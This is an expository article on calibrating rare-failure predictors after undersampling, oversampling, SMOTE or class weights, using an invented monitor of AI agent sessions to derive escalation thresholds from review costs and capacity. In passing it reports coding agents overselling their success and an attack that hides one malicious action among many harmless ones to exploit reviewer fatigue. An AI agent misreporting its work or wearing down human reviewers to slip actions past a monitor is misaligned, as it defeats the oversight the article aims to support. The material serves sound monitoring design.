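# Calibration of rare-failure predictors after resampling and class reweighting

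## Rare failures, rebalanced training data and predicted probabilities

A rare-failure predictor is a model that uses facts about a case to estimate the probability that it is a failure, in a setting where few cases are. Banks use such models to find fraudulent payments, and hospitals use them to find patients with a disease. A newer use is monitoring AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A second model, the monitor, estimates the probability that something went badly wrong in each session, meaning one run of an agent.

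Some failures are far rarer than others. In *SMOTE*, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) put the imbalance in fraud detection at around 100 to 1 and cited reports of up to 100,000 to 1 in other applications. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) counted 1,042 cases of war among 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries since the Second World War, or 0.34%.

The base rate of failures, also called the prior or the prevalence, is their share of a stated population. A base rate needs a stated population because it can vary widely between populations. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language-model judge to look for sessions in which a coding agent seriously oversold its success. The judge flagged 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset and 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, Zhang's organisation.

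The score usually determines whether a person sees the case. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) describes a monitor that raises alerts while an agent is still working. An alert may hand the session to a human, make the agent replan or stop the run, so a false alert causes a needless intervention. Human time is scarce. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), fixed severity-based rules sent 243 findings to human investigators and left 10,210 to automated monitoring.

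### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. At a base rate of 0.1%, a model that never predicts a failure is 99.9% accurate but useless. If 100 of 100,000 cases are failures, a model that catches 80 of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other cases classifies 98,981 cases correctly, so its accuracy is just under 99%. The accuracy paradox is that this model scores lower than the one that never predicts a failure, even though it is more useful.

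The mammography dataset that Chawla and colleagues used has 11,183 samples, of which 260 are calcifications, so labelling every sample normal gives an accuracy of 97.68%. A decision tree on the same data reached about 97%, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026).

Other measures separate the two kinds of error. Recall, called sensitivity in medical papers, is the share of failures that the model flags, which is 80% in the example above. Specificity is the share of non-failures that the model does not flag, here 99%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are failures, here only 80 out of 1,079, or 7.4%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If failures made up 10% of cases, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 90%.

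A more technical objection to accuracy is that it is not always "proper". A performance measure is proper if, on average, no model can score better than the one with the correct probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that classification measures such as accuracy are not proper at cut-offs other than 0.5 or the base rate, so a model with wrong probabilities can score better than the correct one.

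Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, using fraud as an example, note that standard training algorithms that maximise overall accuracy tend to put every case in the majority class. Many practitioners respond by changing the training data.

### Four ways to rebalance a training set

Rebalancing is any change that makes failures count for more in training. The four common methods are easiest to see on a small dataset, such as the one in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022). That dataset has two input variables, 100 failures and 1,900 non-failures, so its base rate is 5%.

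Undersampling keeps all 100 failures, picks 100 of the non-failures at random and discards the other 1,800. Training on the remaining 200 cases takes little compute, but about 95% of the data on non-failures goes unused.

Random oversampling keeps every row and adds copies of the 100 failures, drawn at random with replacement, until there are 1,900 failures. The training set grows to 3,800 rows, and each failure appears 19 times on average. The copies add no new information. Chawla and colleagues found that decision trees trained on such data form small, very specific regions around the duplicated points, which is a form of overfitting.

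SMOTE (short for synthetic minority over-sampling technique) was their answer to that. It makes new failures by interpolating between real ones. The algorithm takes a real failure **x**ᵢ, finds its nearest neighbours among the other failures (usually five), picks one of them, **x**ⱼ, and places a new point somewhere on the line between the two:

**x**_new = **x**ᵢ + λ(**x**ⱼ − **x**ᵢ), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

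In the original SMOTE paper's worked example, the failure is at (6, 4) and its neighbour is at (4, 3). With λ = 0.5, the synthetic failure is at (5, 3.5). The small dataset would need 1,800 synthetic failures to reach balance. Intharah and colleagues counted 34,416 works citing SMOTE by November 2026, including more than 5,000 from 2025.

Class weights leave the data as they are and change the training loss, the measure of error that training minimises. On the small dataset, a weight of 19 on each failure makes the 100 failures count as much as the 1,900 non-failures. With the usual log loss, and p for the predicted probability of failure, the model then minimises

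−19 × (sum of ln p over the failures) − (sum of ln(1 − p) over the non-failures).

This is the same loss that 19 exact copies of every failure would produce, without the extra rows.

All four methods train the model on data in which failures carry half of the total weight, although failures are 5% of cases in the original data.

### Why people rebalance

The most common complaint about models of rare failures is low recall. Most software uses a default cut-off of 0.5, so it flags only cases that the model rates as more likely to fail than not. When failures are rare, few cases have a predicted probability that high, even among those that do fail. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise malignant ovarian tumours, which made up about 20% of their cases. At the 0.5 cut-off, it had a specificity of 96% but found only 31% of the malignancies. Rebalancing the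 training data raised recall to around 70% and lowered specificity to roughly 75%, but lowering the cut-off on the original model had much the same effect.

Discarding non-events also reduces the computation needed for training. King and Zeng complained that datasets the size of theirs are hard to manage and slow to analyse, and that most of the rows are close to irrelevant, such as the one pairing Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, which were never likely to go to war. In logistic regression, the information a row contributes grows with p(1 − p), where p is the row's probability of being an event. A row with p = 0.001 contributes about 0.001, while a row with p = 0.2 contributes 0.16. Actual events tend to have higher values of p, so discarding most of the non-events loses little information.

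A labelled dataset is sometimes rich in failures before anyone rebalances it. Because labels cost money, a team with a limited budget will often collect every known failure and a small random sample of everything else. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. King and Zeng recommended it for the study of wars and estimated that it could save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection. The share of failures in such a dataset depends on the collector's budget, so it can't be used to estimate how often failures happen.

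### Odds, discrimination and calibration

Rebalancing has a simpler effect on odds than on probabilities, so the later calculations use odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has odds of 1, a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9, and a probability of 0.001 has odds of 1/999. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0, 2.20 and −6.91 for the same three probabilities.

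The raw score is the number the trained model outputs before any correction. It can be good or bad in two different ways.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank failures above non-failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

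A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 2% of the cases to which it assigns a 2% probability of failure do fail. Analysts often summarise calibration with two fitted numbers, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope. The intercept is ideally 0, and a negative value means that predictions are too high overall. The slope is ideally 1. A lower value means that predictions are too extreme, and a higher value means that they are not extreme enough.

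A model can have either quality without the other. One that gives every case the base rate is calibrated, but it cannot tell any case from any other. The reverse is the situation that matters for rebalanced models, and five invented cases are enough to show it:

| Case | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | No failure | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 3 | No failure | 0.80 | 0.10 |
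| 4 | No failure | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 5 | No failure | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Both scores put the one failure on top, so both have an AUROC of 1. But a set of probabilities also implies a number of failures, which is simply their sum. Score A implies 3.65 failures among these five cases, and there was one. Score B implies exactly one. (Five cases are far too few to establish that score B is calibrated. They are enough to make score A look very bad.)

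Rank-based measures cannot detect this miscalibration. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues give an extreme example in which dividing all the probabilities from a cancer model by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at very high risk would then appear to need no major surgery.

### What the score is for

How much calibration matters depends on what people do with the score.

If reviewers have time for 500 cases a day and take the 500 with the highest scores, only the order of the scores matters, so any transformation that preserves the order gives them the same cases. This kind of queue requires discrimination but not calibration. Calibration matters when a queue mixes scores from two models, or when some failures would be much more serious than others, because the order then depends on the actual size of the risks.

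A yes/no decision needs a cut-off, and whether the scores need calibration depends on how the cut-off is chosen. A team can try several values on labelled data and keep the one that works best, even if the scores are not calibrated. In *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability*, Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013) show that a good ranking model can become a good classifier with a suitable cut-off, and a good probability model if its scores are calibrated. The right cut-off and calibration depend on the population, so a team has to estimate both from data.

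The other way is to set the cut-off as a probability and send a case to a human if its predicted risk of failure is higher. This escalation threshold only works as intended if the scores near it are calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of heart disease risk with almost identical discrimination (AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776). Doctors treated a ten-year risk of 20% as the threshold for intervention. The well-calibrated model put 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 above that threshold, while the other model, which had the slightly higher AUROC, overestimated risk and put 206 above it.

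Stating a risk is the most demanding use of the scores, because people rely on the numbers themselves. If a report for a manager gives a session a 2% chance of being a failure, or forecasts next week's failures by adding up the scores, the scores must be calibrated over the whole range that people will read.

### The running example

The examples from here on use an invented company that runs 1,000,000 AI agent sessions a week, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are failures. A monitor gives every session a raw score. Its developers trained it on equal numbers of failures and non-failures, so its training base rate was 50%, while the base rate in use is 0.1%. A human review costs $50, and a missed failure costs $10,000. Reviewing every session would cost $50 million a week, and reviewing none would cost $10 million in missed failures, so the company has to choose which sessions to review.

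Suppose the monitor gives a session a raw score of 0.90. Taken at face value, this means that nine in ten such sessions are failures, and the expected loss from ignoring one is $9,000. But if the score was correct for the balanced data used to train the monitor, the risk in actual use is about 0.9% and the expected loss is about $90. The raw score is then about 100 times too high, but it is still informative because 0.9% is nine times the base rate. The calculation appears later, in the explanation of how rebalancing changes predicted probabilities.

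There are two main ways to repair such a score. A prior-shift correction uses a formula to rescale the score's odds from one base rate to another, here from 50% to 0.1%. Recalibration fits a map from raw scores to probabilities, using labelled cases held out from training. Those cases should form a natural-rate sample, one that represents the population on which the predictor is used. The sample can be drawn at random from that population or weighted to restore its proportions.

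## Setting the escalation threshold from costs and review capacity

For each session, the company in the running example can pay $50 for a review or accept the risk of a $10,000 loss. This decision determines where the monitor's probabilities have to be accurate, so it comes before any work on calibration.

### The expected-cost rule

A cost table lists what each combination of decision and outcome costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the theory for tables with a row for each decision and a column for each true outcome. If a review always prevents the loss, the company's table is:

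| | Not a failure | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Do not review | C(0,0) = $0 | C(0,1) = $10,000 |
| Review | C(1,0) = $50 | C(1,1) = $50 |

In C(i, j), i is the decision (1 for review) and j is the outcome (1 for failure). For a session with probability p of being a failure, reviewing has an expected cost of (1 − p)C(1,0) + pC(1,1), and not reviewing has an expected cost of (1 − p)C(0,0) + pC(0,1). Reviewing is at least as cheap when

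(1 − p)[C(1,0) − C(0,0)] ≤ p[C(0,1) − C(1,1)].

The left side is the expected waste from reviewing a harmless session, and the right side is the expected saving from reviewing a failure. The escalation threshold p* is the value of p that makes them equal:

p* = [C(1,0) − C(0,0)] / ([C(1,0) − C(0,0)] + [C(0,1) − C(1,1)]).

Here p* = 50 / (50 + 9,950) = 0.005, so the company should escalate a session when its risk exceeds 0.5%. Equivalently, a review pays for itself when p × $10,000 exceeds $50.

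The best threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that for a calibrated model it equals the cost of acting divided by the loss from failing to act, under a cost model that dates back to 1922. The default cut-off of 0.5 would suit this company only if a review cost $5,000. Accuracy, which treats both kinds of error as equally costly, was still the most common measure in papers from two of the three 2024 conferences they surveyed.

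The monitor's probabilities therefore need to be accurate around 0.5%. If it scores a 20% risk as 40%, the company reviews the session either way. Small errors close to the threshold are cheap too, since reviewing a session with a 0.4% risk wastes only $10 on average. But if a session with a 5% risk gets a score of 0.4%, the company skips a review that would have saved $450 on average. Uncorrected raw scores are useless with this threshold. A raw score of 0.5% from the rebalanced monitor corresponds to a real risk of about five in a million, so the company would end up reviewing sessions with almost no risk. (Rebalancing has much the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold, as the next section explains.)

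### Mistakes in cost tables

Elkan gives two conditions for a reasonable cost table. Reviewing a harmless session must cost more than leaving it alone, and missing a failure must cost more than reviewing it. If only one condition holds, the same decision is best for every session and no model is needed. For example, if a review cost $12,000, it would never be worth paying for. If staff already had to read every session, reviewing would add no cost and the company should escalate everything.

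Every entry in the cost table must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan gives an example that breaks this rule, the cost table supplied with a dataset of German loan applicants. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The table includes the lost profit as a cost when the bank refuses a good applicant, but omits the same profit when the bank lends to one and earns it.

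This mistake distorts totals. Suppose one bank has one customer in each of the four cells, and another has four customers who all receive loans and repay them. According to the table, the banks differ by 6, but their assets actually differ by 8. The threshold for refusing a loan is still correct, at a one-in-six risk of default, because adding a constant to a column does not change any decision (Ling and Sheng, 2008, *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*).

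A similar mistake can move the threshold. Someone filling in the monitor's table might enter $0 for a reviewed failure because the decision was correct, forgetting that the review still cost $50. With the company's costs, this barely changes the threshold, which becomes 0.498% instead of 0.5%. If a review cost $5,000, however, the same mistake would lower the threshold from 50% to 33%.

### When reviewers miss failures

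Reviewers do not catch everything. If they catch only half of the failures they see, a reviewed failure costs $50 plus half of $10,000 on average, or $5,050. The threshold is then 50 / (50 + 4,950), or 1%. For a review that costs c, a loss of L and a catch rate of r, the rule is

p* = c / (rL).

If reviewers miss half of the failures, the formula implies sending them fewer sessions, because each review has a lower expected benefit. A manager who learns of the misses may want to send more instead.

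The same relationship holds in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives a treatment threshold equal to the harm of the treatment divided by the proportion of bad outcomes it prevents. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug with a 1% risk of a side effect about as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worth taking when the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%.

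### Net benefit and the exchange rate

People often cannot estimate the cost of a missed failure, but they may be able to say how many false alarms they would accept to catch one. Vickers and Elkin based a method on this idea in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This implies a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The company's threshold of 0.5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 199, so it should accept up to 199 false alarms for each failure caught.

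Net benefit uses this exchange rate to combine both results into one number. For n cases,

net benefit = (failures caught / n) − (false alarms / n) × p* / (1 − p*).

Suppose the company's monitor has a recall of 90% and flags 1% of harmless sessions. Each week it catches 900 failures and raises 9,990 false alarms. Since 199 false alarms cost as much as one catch saves, the false alarms cancel out about 50 of the catches. That leaves a net benefit of 850 per million sessions, the same as catching 850 failures with no false alarms. Each of those 850 is worth $9,950 (the loss minus the cost of the review), so the monitor saves the company about $8.46 million a week compared with no reviews. Reviewing every session has a net benefit of −4,020 per million, so it costs $40 million a week more than reviewing none.

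A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, which helps when people disagree about costs. If estimates of the loss from a missed failure range from $2,000 to $50,000, the corresponding thresholds range from 2.5% down to 0.1%. A monitor that has a higher net benefit than the alternatives over that whole range is the best choice whichever estimate is right. Flores and colleagues also developed versions of standard scores for probability accuracy, which average performance over only the plausible range of thresholds. Unlike AUROC, net benefit can reveal miscalibration, because it counts the catches and false alarms from applying the threshold to the predicted probabilities.

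### Precision when failures are rare

The monitor flags 10,890 sessions a week, and 900 of them are failures, so its precision is 8.3%. Reviewing all the flagged sessions costs $544,500, or $605 for each failure caught, and each failure caught avoids a loss of $10,000. Review would be worth its cost even with far more false alarms, though reviewers who find nothing wrong in 11 of every 12 sessions may conclude that the monitor is poor.

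The overall precision of the flagged group is a bad guide to where the cut-off should be. A group with a precision of 8.3% can include thousands of sessions with a risk of 0.1%, and reviewing those wastes money. The cut-off should be where the lowest-risk flagged session has a risk of 0.5%.

Precision depends on the base rate, so a test set can also give a misleading figure. On a benchmark where half the sessions were failures, this monitor would have a precision of 98.9%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) leaves out a common precision-based measure for this reason and reports recall at a false-alarm rate below 10%, which does not depend on the base rate. But at a 10% rate, the invented company would get 99,900 false alarms a week, which is far too many.

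### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose reviewers can take only 5,000 sessions a week. The company can no longer review every session above 0.5%, so it sets the cut-off by rank instead, and reviewers take the 5,000 sessions with the highest risk. Pramod and colleagues argue that review capacity usually determines a monitor's cut-off in practice. Flores and colleagues show that when the quota is fixed, precision, recall and net benefit within the quota all rank competing models the same way.

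Flagging cases by rank can work well even when a model's probabilities are poor. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compared two models on the same test data over a range of costs. Model A ranked cases better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.67 for model B, but its probabilities were less accurate. When the cut-off treated the scores as probabilities, A had an average loss of 0.328 and B had 0.231. When the costs determined what share of cases to flag, A's loss fell to 0.188, while B's rose slightly to 0.248. A monitor trained on rebalanced data and not yet corrected is similar to model A, so a company is safer flagging cases by rank until it has calibrated the scores.

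Ranking requires scores that distinguish between the most suspicious sessions. Many language-model monitors score suspicion on a scale such as 1 to 10, so many sessions can share the highest score. Pramod and colleagues built one monitor that gave the maximum score to about a quarter of benign sessions on one of their two types of attack. Any cut-off that flagged any sessions would therefore have a false-alarm rate at least that high. If the company's monitor gave its top score to 1% of benign sessions, 9,990 of them would tie for 5,000 review places.

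Suppose instead that the ranking works well and the top 5,000 sessions include 800 failures. A random 5,000 of the flagged sessions would include about 413. The company then pays $250,000 a week for reviews and loses $2 million to the 200 failures it misses. If it could review all 10,890 flagged sessions, its total cost would be $705,500 a week lower.

Calibrated probabilities remain useful under a quota because they can be used, for example, to estimate the value of adding a reviewer. If the session in 5,000th place has a risk of 3%, reviewing the next one costs $50 and prevents almost $300 in losses on average. An extra reviewer who took 100 sessions a week would cost $5,000 a week and prevent nearly $30,000 in losses. Raw scores would rank the sessions in the same order, but they could not be used for this calculation.

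The same reasoning applies to more expensive capacity. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) studied a hypothetical model for admitting patients to an intensive care unit with three free beds. The shortage reduced the model's net benefit. Converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovered some of it, although false positives then carried a higher penalty. For the monitoring company, the equivalent might be overtime at $200 a review. The threshold for overtime reviews would be 2%, so they would be worthwhile for sessions with risks between 2% and 3% that missed the ordinary quota.

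Calibration also matters when several monitors share a team of reviewers. The company's rebalanced monitor gives a score of 0.90 to a session with a real risk of 0.9%, while a monitor trained at the natural rate might give 0.03 to a session with a real risk of 3%. A queue sorted by raw score would put the safer session first, and sessions from the rebalanced monitor could take up most of the reviewers' time.

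A quota can also hide a change in overall risk, because the queue would still contain 5,000 sessions if failures doubled to 2,000 in one week. The sum of the calibrated probabilities over all sessions would rise, but by less than the true increase until someone adjusted the scores to the new base rate. In a very quiet week, the last sessions in the quota might have a risk below the 0.5% threshold. Reviewers should therefore work down the ranking until they run out of time or the risk falls below the threshold.

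### Reviewer fatigue

The calculations so far assume that reviewers work as well on their five-hundredth session as on their first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more activity than people can check. Reviewers begin to trust automated outputs too much or approve requests by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human.

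*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how reviewer fatigue affects a guard for coding agents. The guard gives each action a risk score and either lets it run or sends it to a human. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, most of them deliberately difficult, as safe (42), needing approval (52) or to be blocked (31). The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

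Turan then varied the guard's threshold. A guard that escalates too little lets dangerous actions run, and one that escalates too much wears out the reviewer. In each case the safest setting was below full escalation:

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
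|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Attackers can also exploit reviewer fatigue. In another simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions. A guard that escalated 26% of routine actions resisted until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

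The study demonstrates a mechanism, but its percentages are unsuitable for setting a real threshold. Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which is not based on data from people. One person assigned the labels, and three language models playing different types of reviewer agreed only moderately about them (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, the best escalation rate of 64% does not apply to a monitor for which 0.1% of sessions are failures.

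Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and one permission prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement, and people clicking through prompts in a test environment are much less careful than people doing a $50 review. Still, if catch rates like these applied to the invented company, the fall from 17% to 5% would raise its threshold from 2.9% to 10%.

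When fatigue matters, each extra review raises costs by making the other reviews slightly worse. Suppose that the 5,000 sessions in the queue include 800 failures, that reviewers catch nearly all of them, and that each extra 100 reviews lowers the catch rate by 0.1 percentage points. One more review then causes an expected 0.008 extra misses, which cost $80. With the $50 fee, the review costs $130, so the threshold rises from 0.5% to 1.3%. Turan proposes as future work that guards escalate according to the expected benefit of a review, given how much attention reviewers have left. A company would first need to measure its own reviewers' fatigue, for example by placing known failures in the queue at different times of day.

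### More than two responses

A company can do more than review a session or ignore it. Pauker and Kassirer addressed a similar problem for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), deriving two thresholds that separate three actions. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat immediately above the higher one, and between them order a test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

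The method extends to any number of responses. Suppose that the company can log a session, review it afterwards, pause it until someone has checked it, or shut it down. A later review prevents only half of the loss, because some of the damage has already happened. The other costs in this table are also invented:

| Response | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Expected total cost at risk p | Cheapest when the risk is |
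|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | $0 | 0% | 10,000p | below 1% |
| Review afterwards | $50 | 50% | 50 + 5,000p | 1% to 6.25% |
| Pause and check | $300 | 90% | 300 + 1,000p | 6.25% to 50% |
| Shut down | $800 | 100% | 800 | above 50% |

Each threshold is the extra cost of the stronger response divided by the extra loss it prevents. Pausing costs $250 more than a later review and prevents another $4,000 of the loss, so its threshold is 250 / 4,000, or 6.25%. If shutting down cost $2,000, it would never be the best choice, because pausing would be cheaper even if failure were certain. Elkan calls such an option dominated, and the company can remove it from the table.

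With more possible responses, the predicted probabilities must be accurate near more thresholds, here around 1%, 6% and 50%. The highest threshold is probably the hardest to check, because few sessions have a risk near 50% when failures are this rare.

The less disruption a false alarm causes, the lower the threshold can be. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that takes advantage of this. When the system blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm typically causes only one retry. A human becomes involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A fast filter checks potentially risky actions and flags 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower model then reasons about the flagged actions, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate on a small set of real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

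### Failures of unequal severity

The running example gives every failure the same cost, but an agent that overwrites a scratch file does far less harm than one that deletes a production database. When severity varies, the company should compare expected losses instead of probabilities. A session with a 2% risk of a $1,000 failure has an expected loss of $20 and is not worth a $50 review. One with a 0.3% risk of a $100,000 failure has an expected loss of $300 and is worth reviewing, although its probability is below 0.5%. The probability threshold therefore depends on the cost of the failure, and is 5% for a $1,000 failure and 0.05% for a $100,000 one.

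Elkan applies this idea to card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment earns the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the risk of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%.

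When failures differ in cost, ranking sessions by expected loss also requires calibrated scores. Suppose the rebalanced monitor gives sessions A and B raw scores of 0.90 and 0.50, when their real risks are about 0.9% and 0.1%. If a failure would cost $10,000 in A and $50,000 in B, the expected losses are about $90 and $50, so A should come first. Multiplying the costs by the raw scores instead gives $9,000 and $25,000, which puts B first. The order changes because rebalancing inflates low risks by a larger factor than high ones.

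Before multiplying severity ratings by probabilities, a company has to convert them into costs, or at least into weights that reflect how much worse one failure is than another. Anthropic, for example, graded harm in its coding sessions from 0, for a reversible change to local files, to 10, for irreversible damage across a whole company. Such ratings rank failures, but a 10 may be thousands of times as bad as a 5.

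When a failure would be very severe, the escalation threshold can be too low to check against data. If a failure would cost $10 million, a $50 review is worthwhile once the risk reaches five in a million. At that rate, a million sessions would contain about five failures, far too few to check whether the monitor can distinguish a risk of five in a million from a risk of fifty in a million. For actions this dangerous, a fixed rule, such as requiring approval before an agent deletes any production data, is safer than a threshold on the score.

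## How resampling and class weights change the predicted probability

The monitor in the running example gives a score of 0.90 to sessions that fail only about 0.9% of the time, because its developers balanced the training data. Non-failures are 999 times as common as failures overall, so the developers keep every failure but only one in 999 non-failures. Suppose 1,000 sessions have identical features and nine of them fail. Resampling keeps all nine failures but only about one of the 991 non-failures. Failures now make up about nine in ten of these sessions, so the monitor is trained to predict a failure probability of about 0.90 for them.

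Rebalancing multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor in every group of similar sessions, so anyone who knows the factor can divide it out.

### Undersampling and oversampling

Let p be the real probability that a session with inputs x is a failure, and let b be the chance that undersampling keeps a non-failure. Bayes' rule gives the probability of failure among the sessions that stay in the training set:

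P(failure, given x and kept) = P(kept, given failure) × p / [P(kept, given failure) × p + P(kept, given non-failure) × (1 − p)].

Undersampling keeps every failure, so the chance of keeping a failure is 1 and the chance of keeping a non-failure is b. Writing p_s for the probability after sampling,

p_s = p / [p + b(1 − p)].

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?*, derive the effect in this form. It looks simpler in odds:

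p_s / (1 − p_s) = (1/b) × p / (1 − p).

Undersampling multiplies the odds of failure by 1/b, which is 999 in the running example. To undo it, multiply the odds of the raw score by b. In probabilities, the inverse is

p = b p_s / (b p_s + 1 − p_s).

Undersampling adds the same constant to the log-odds of every session, here ln 999 = 6.91. The correction subtracts this constant, which does not change the order of the sessions, so the AUROC stays the same.

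Random oversampling changes the odds in the same way. If the training set contains each failure c times on average and each non-failure once, the odds of failure are c times as high as in the original data.

### Class weights

For class weights, the derivation starts from the training loss. Suppose that a failure has weight w, that a non-failure has weight 1, and that the model predicts q for sessions with a real risk of p. The average log loss on those sessions is

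−w p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Training pushes q towards the value that minimises this. Setting the derivative to zero gives wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and therefore

q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p).

A weight of w multiplies the odds by w, and dividing the odds by w recovers the real risk. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Misaligned by Design* that, for any number of classes, the best prediction for each class is its probability times its weight, rescaled so that the predictions add up to 1. In one of their examples, a model reads chest X-rays with a weight of 99 on pneumonia, so the best prediction for a patient with a 1% risk is 50%.

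Only the ratio between the weights matters. Software that balances the classes automatically often sets both weights. For the company's sessions, it might use 500 for failures and 0.5005 for non-failures, so the factor to divide out is their ratio, 999, not 500.

Developers often combine methods, and the factors multiply. Keeping one in 100 non-failures and giving failures a weight of 9.99 also raises the odds 999-fold. In general, let k be the number of times each failure counts in training divided by the number of times each non-failure counts. A raw score s then corresponds to a risk of

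p = s / [s + k(1 − s)].

The training log has to record every step that affects k. If one engineer balances the classes by undersampling and another leaves in a class weight calculated from the original data, k is 999 × 999, or almost a million.

### One formula in four notations

Researchers in several fields have published this correction in different forms. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker use the base rates instead of the sampling rate. They multiply each class's predicted probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1. King and Zeng change the intercept of a logistic regression, which is the constant in its formula for the log-odds. An advertising paper, *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), corrects the predicted click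 rate of a model trained on all the clicks and a sample of the non-clicks.

| Source | Published form | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Dal Pozzolo and colleagues | p = βp_s / (βp_s − p_s + 1) | β: share of non-failures kept |
| Saerens and colleagues | p = (π/π_t)s / [(π/π_t)s + ((1 − π)/(1 − π_t))(1 − s)] | π_t, π: base rates in training and in use |
| King and Zeng | new intercept = β₀ − ln[((1 − τ)/τ)(ȳ/(1 − ȳ))] | τ, ȳ: base rates in the population and in the sample |
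| *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* | q = p / [p + (1 − p)/w] | p: raw score; w: share of non-clicks kept |

The formulas agree when converted to odds. In the fraud formula, p/(1 − p) equals β times the odds of p_s. In the advertising formula, q/(1 − q) equals w times the odds of the raw score, where w is a sampling rate, not a class weight. In Saerens and colleagues' formula, the corrected odds equal the odds of s times [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − π_t)/π_t]. When π_t is 50% and π is 0.1%, that multiplier is 1/999. King and Zeng's correction subtracts the natural logarithm of 999 from the intercept, which lowers every session's log-odds by 6.91.

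The idea is older than any of these papers. King and Zeng report that epidemiologists usually credit it to Prentice and Pyke (1979), while econometricians credit Manski and Lerman (1977), who in turn credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

The versions do differ in what they correct for. Undoing the sampling returns the base rate of the data before sampling, which may not be the base rate in use. Suppose that the developers balanced an old dataset in which 0.2% of sessions were failures. Undoing the sampling turns a raw score of 0.90 into 1.8%, which was right when the company collected the data. If only 0.1% of sessions fail now, the right answer is 0.9%. A formula with both base rates makes the whole correction in one step, provided that someone knows the current rate. (A later section deals with rates that are unknown or moving.)

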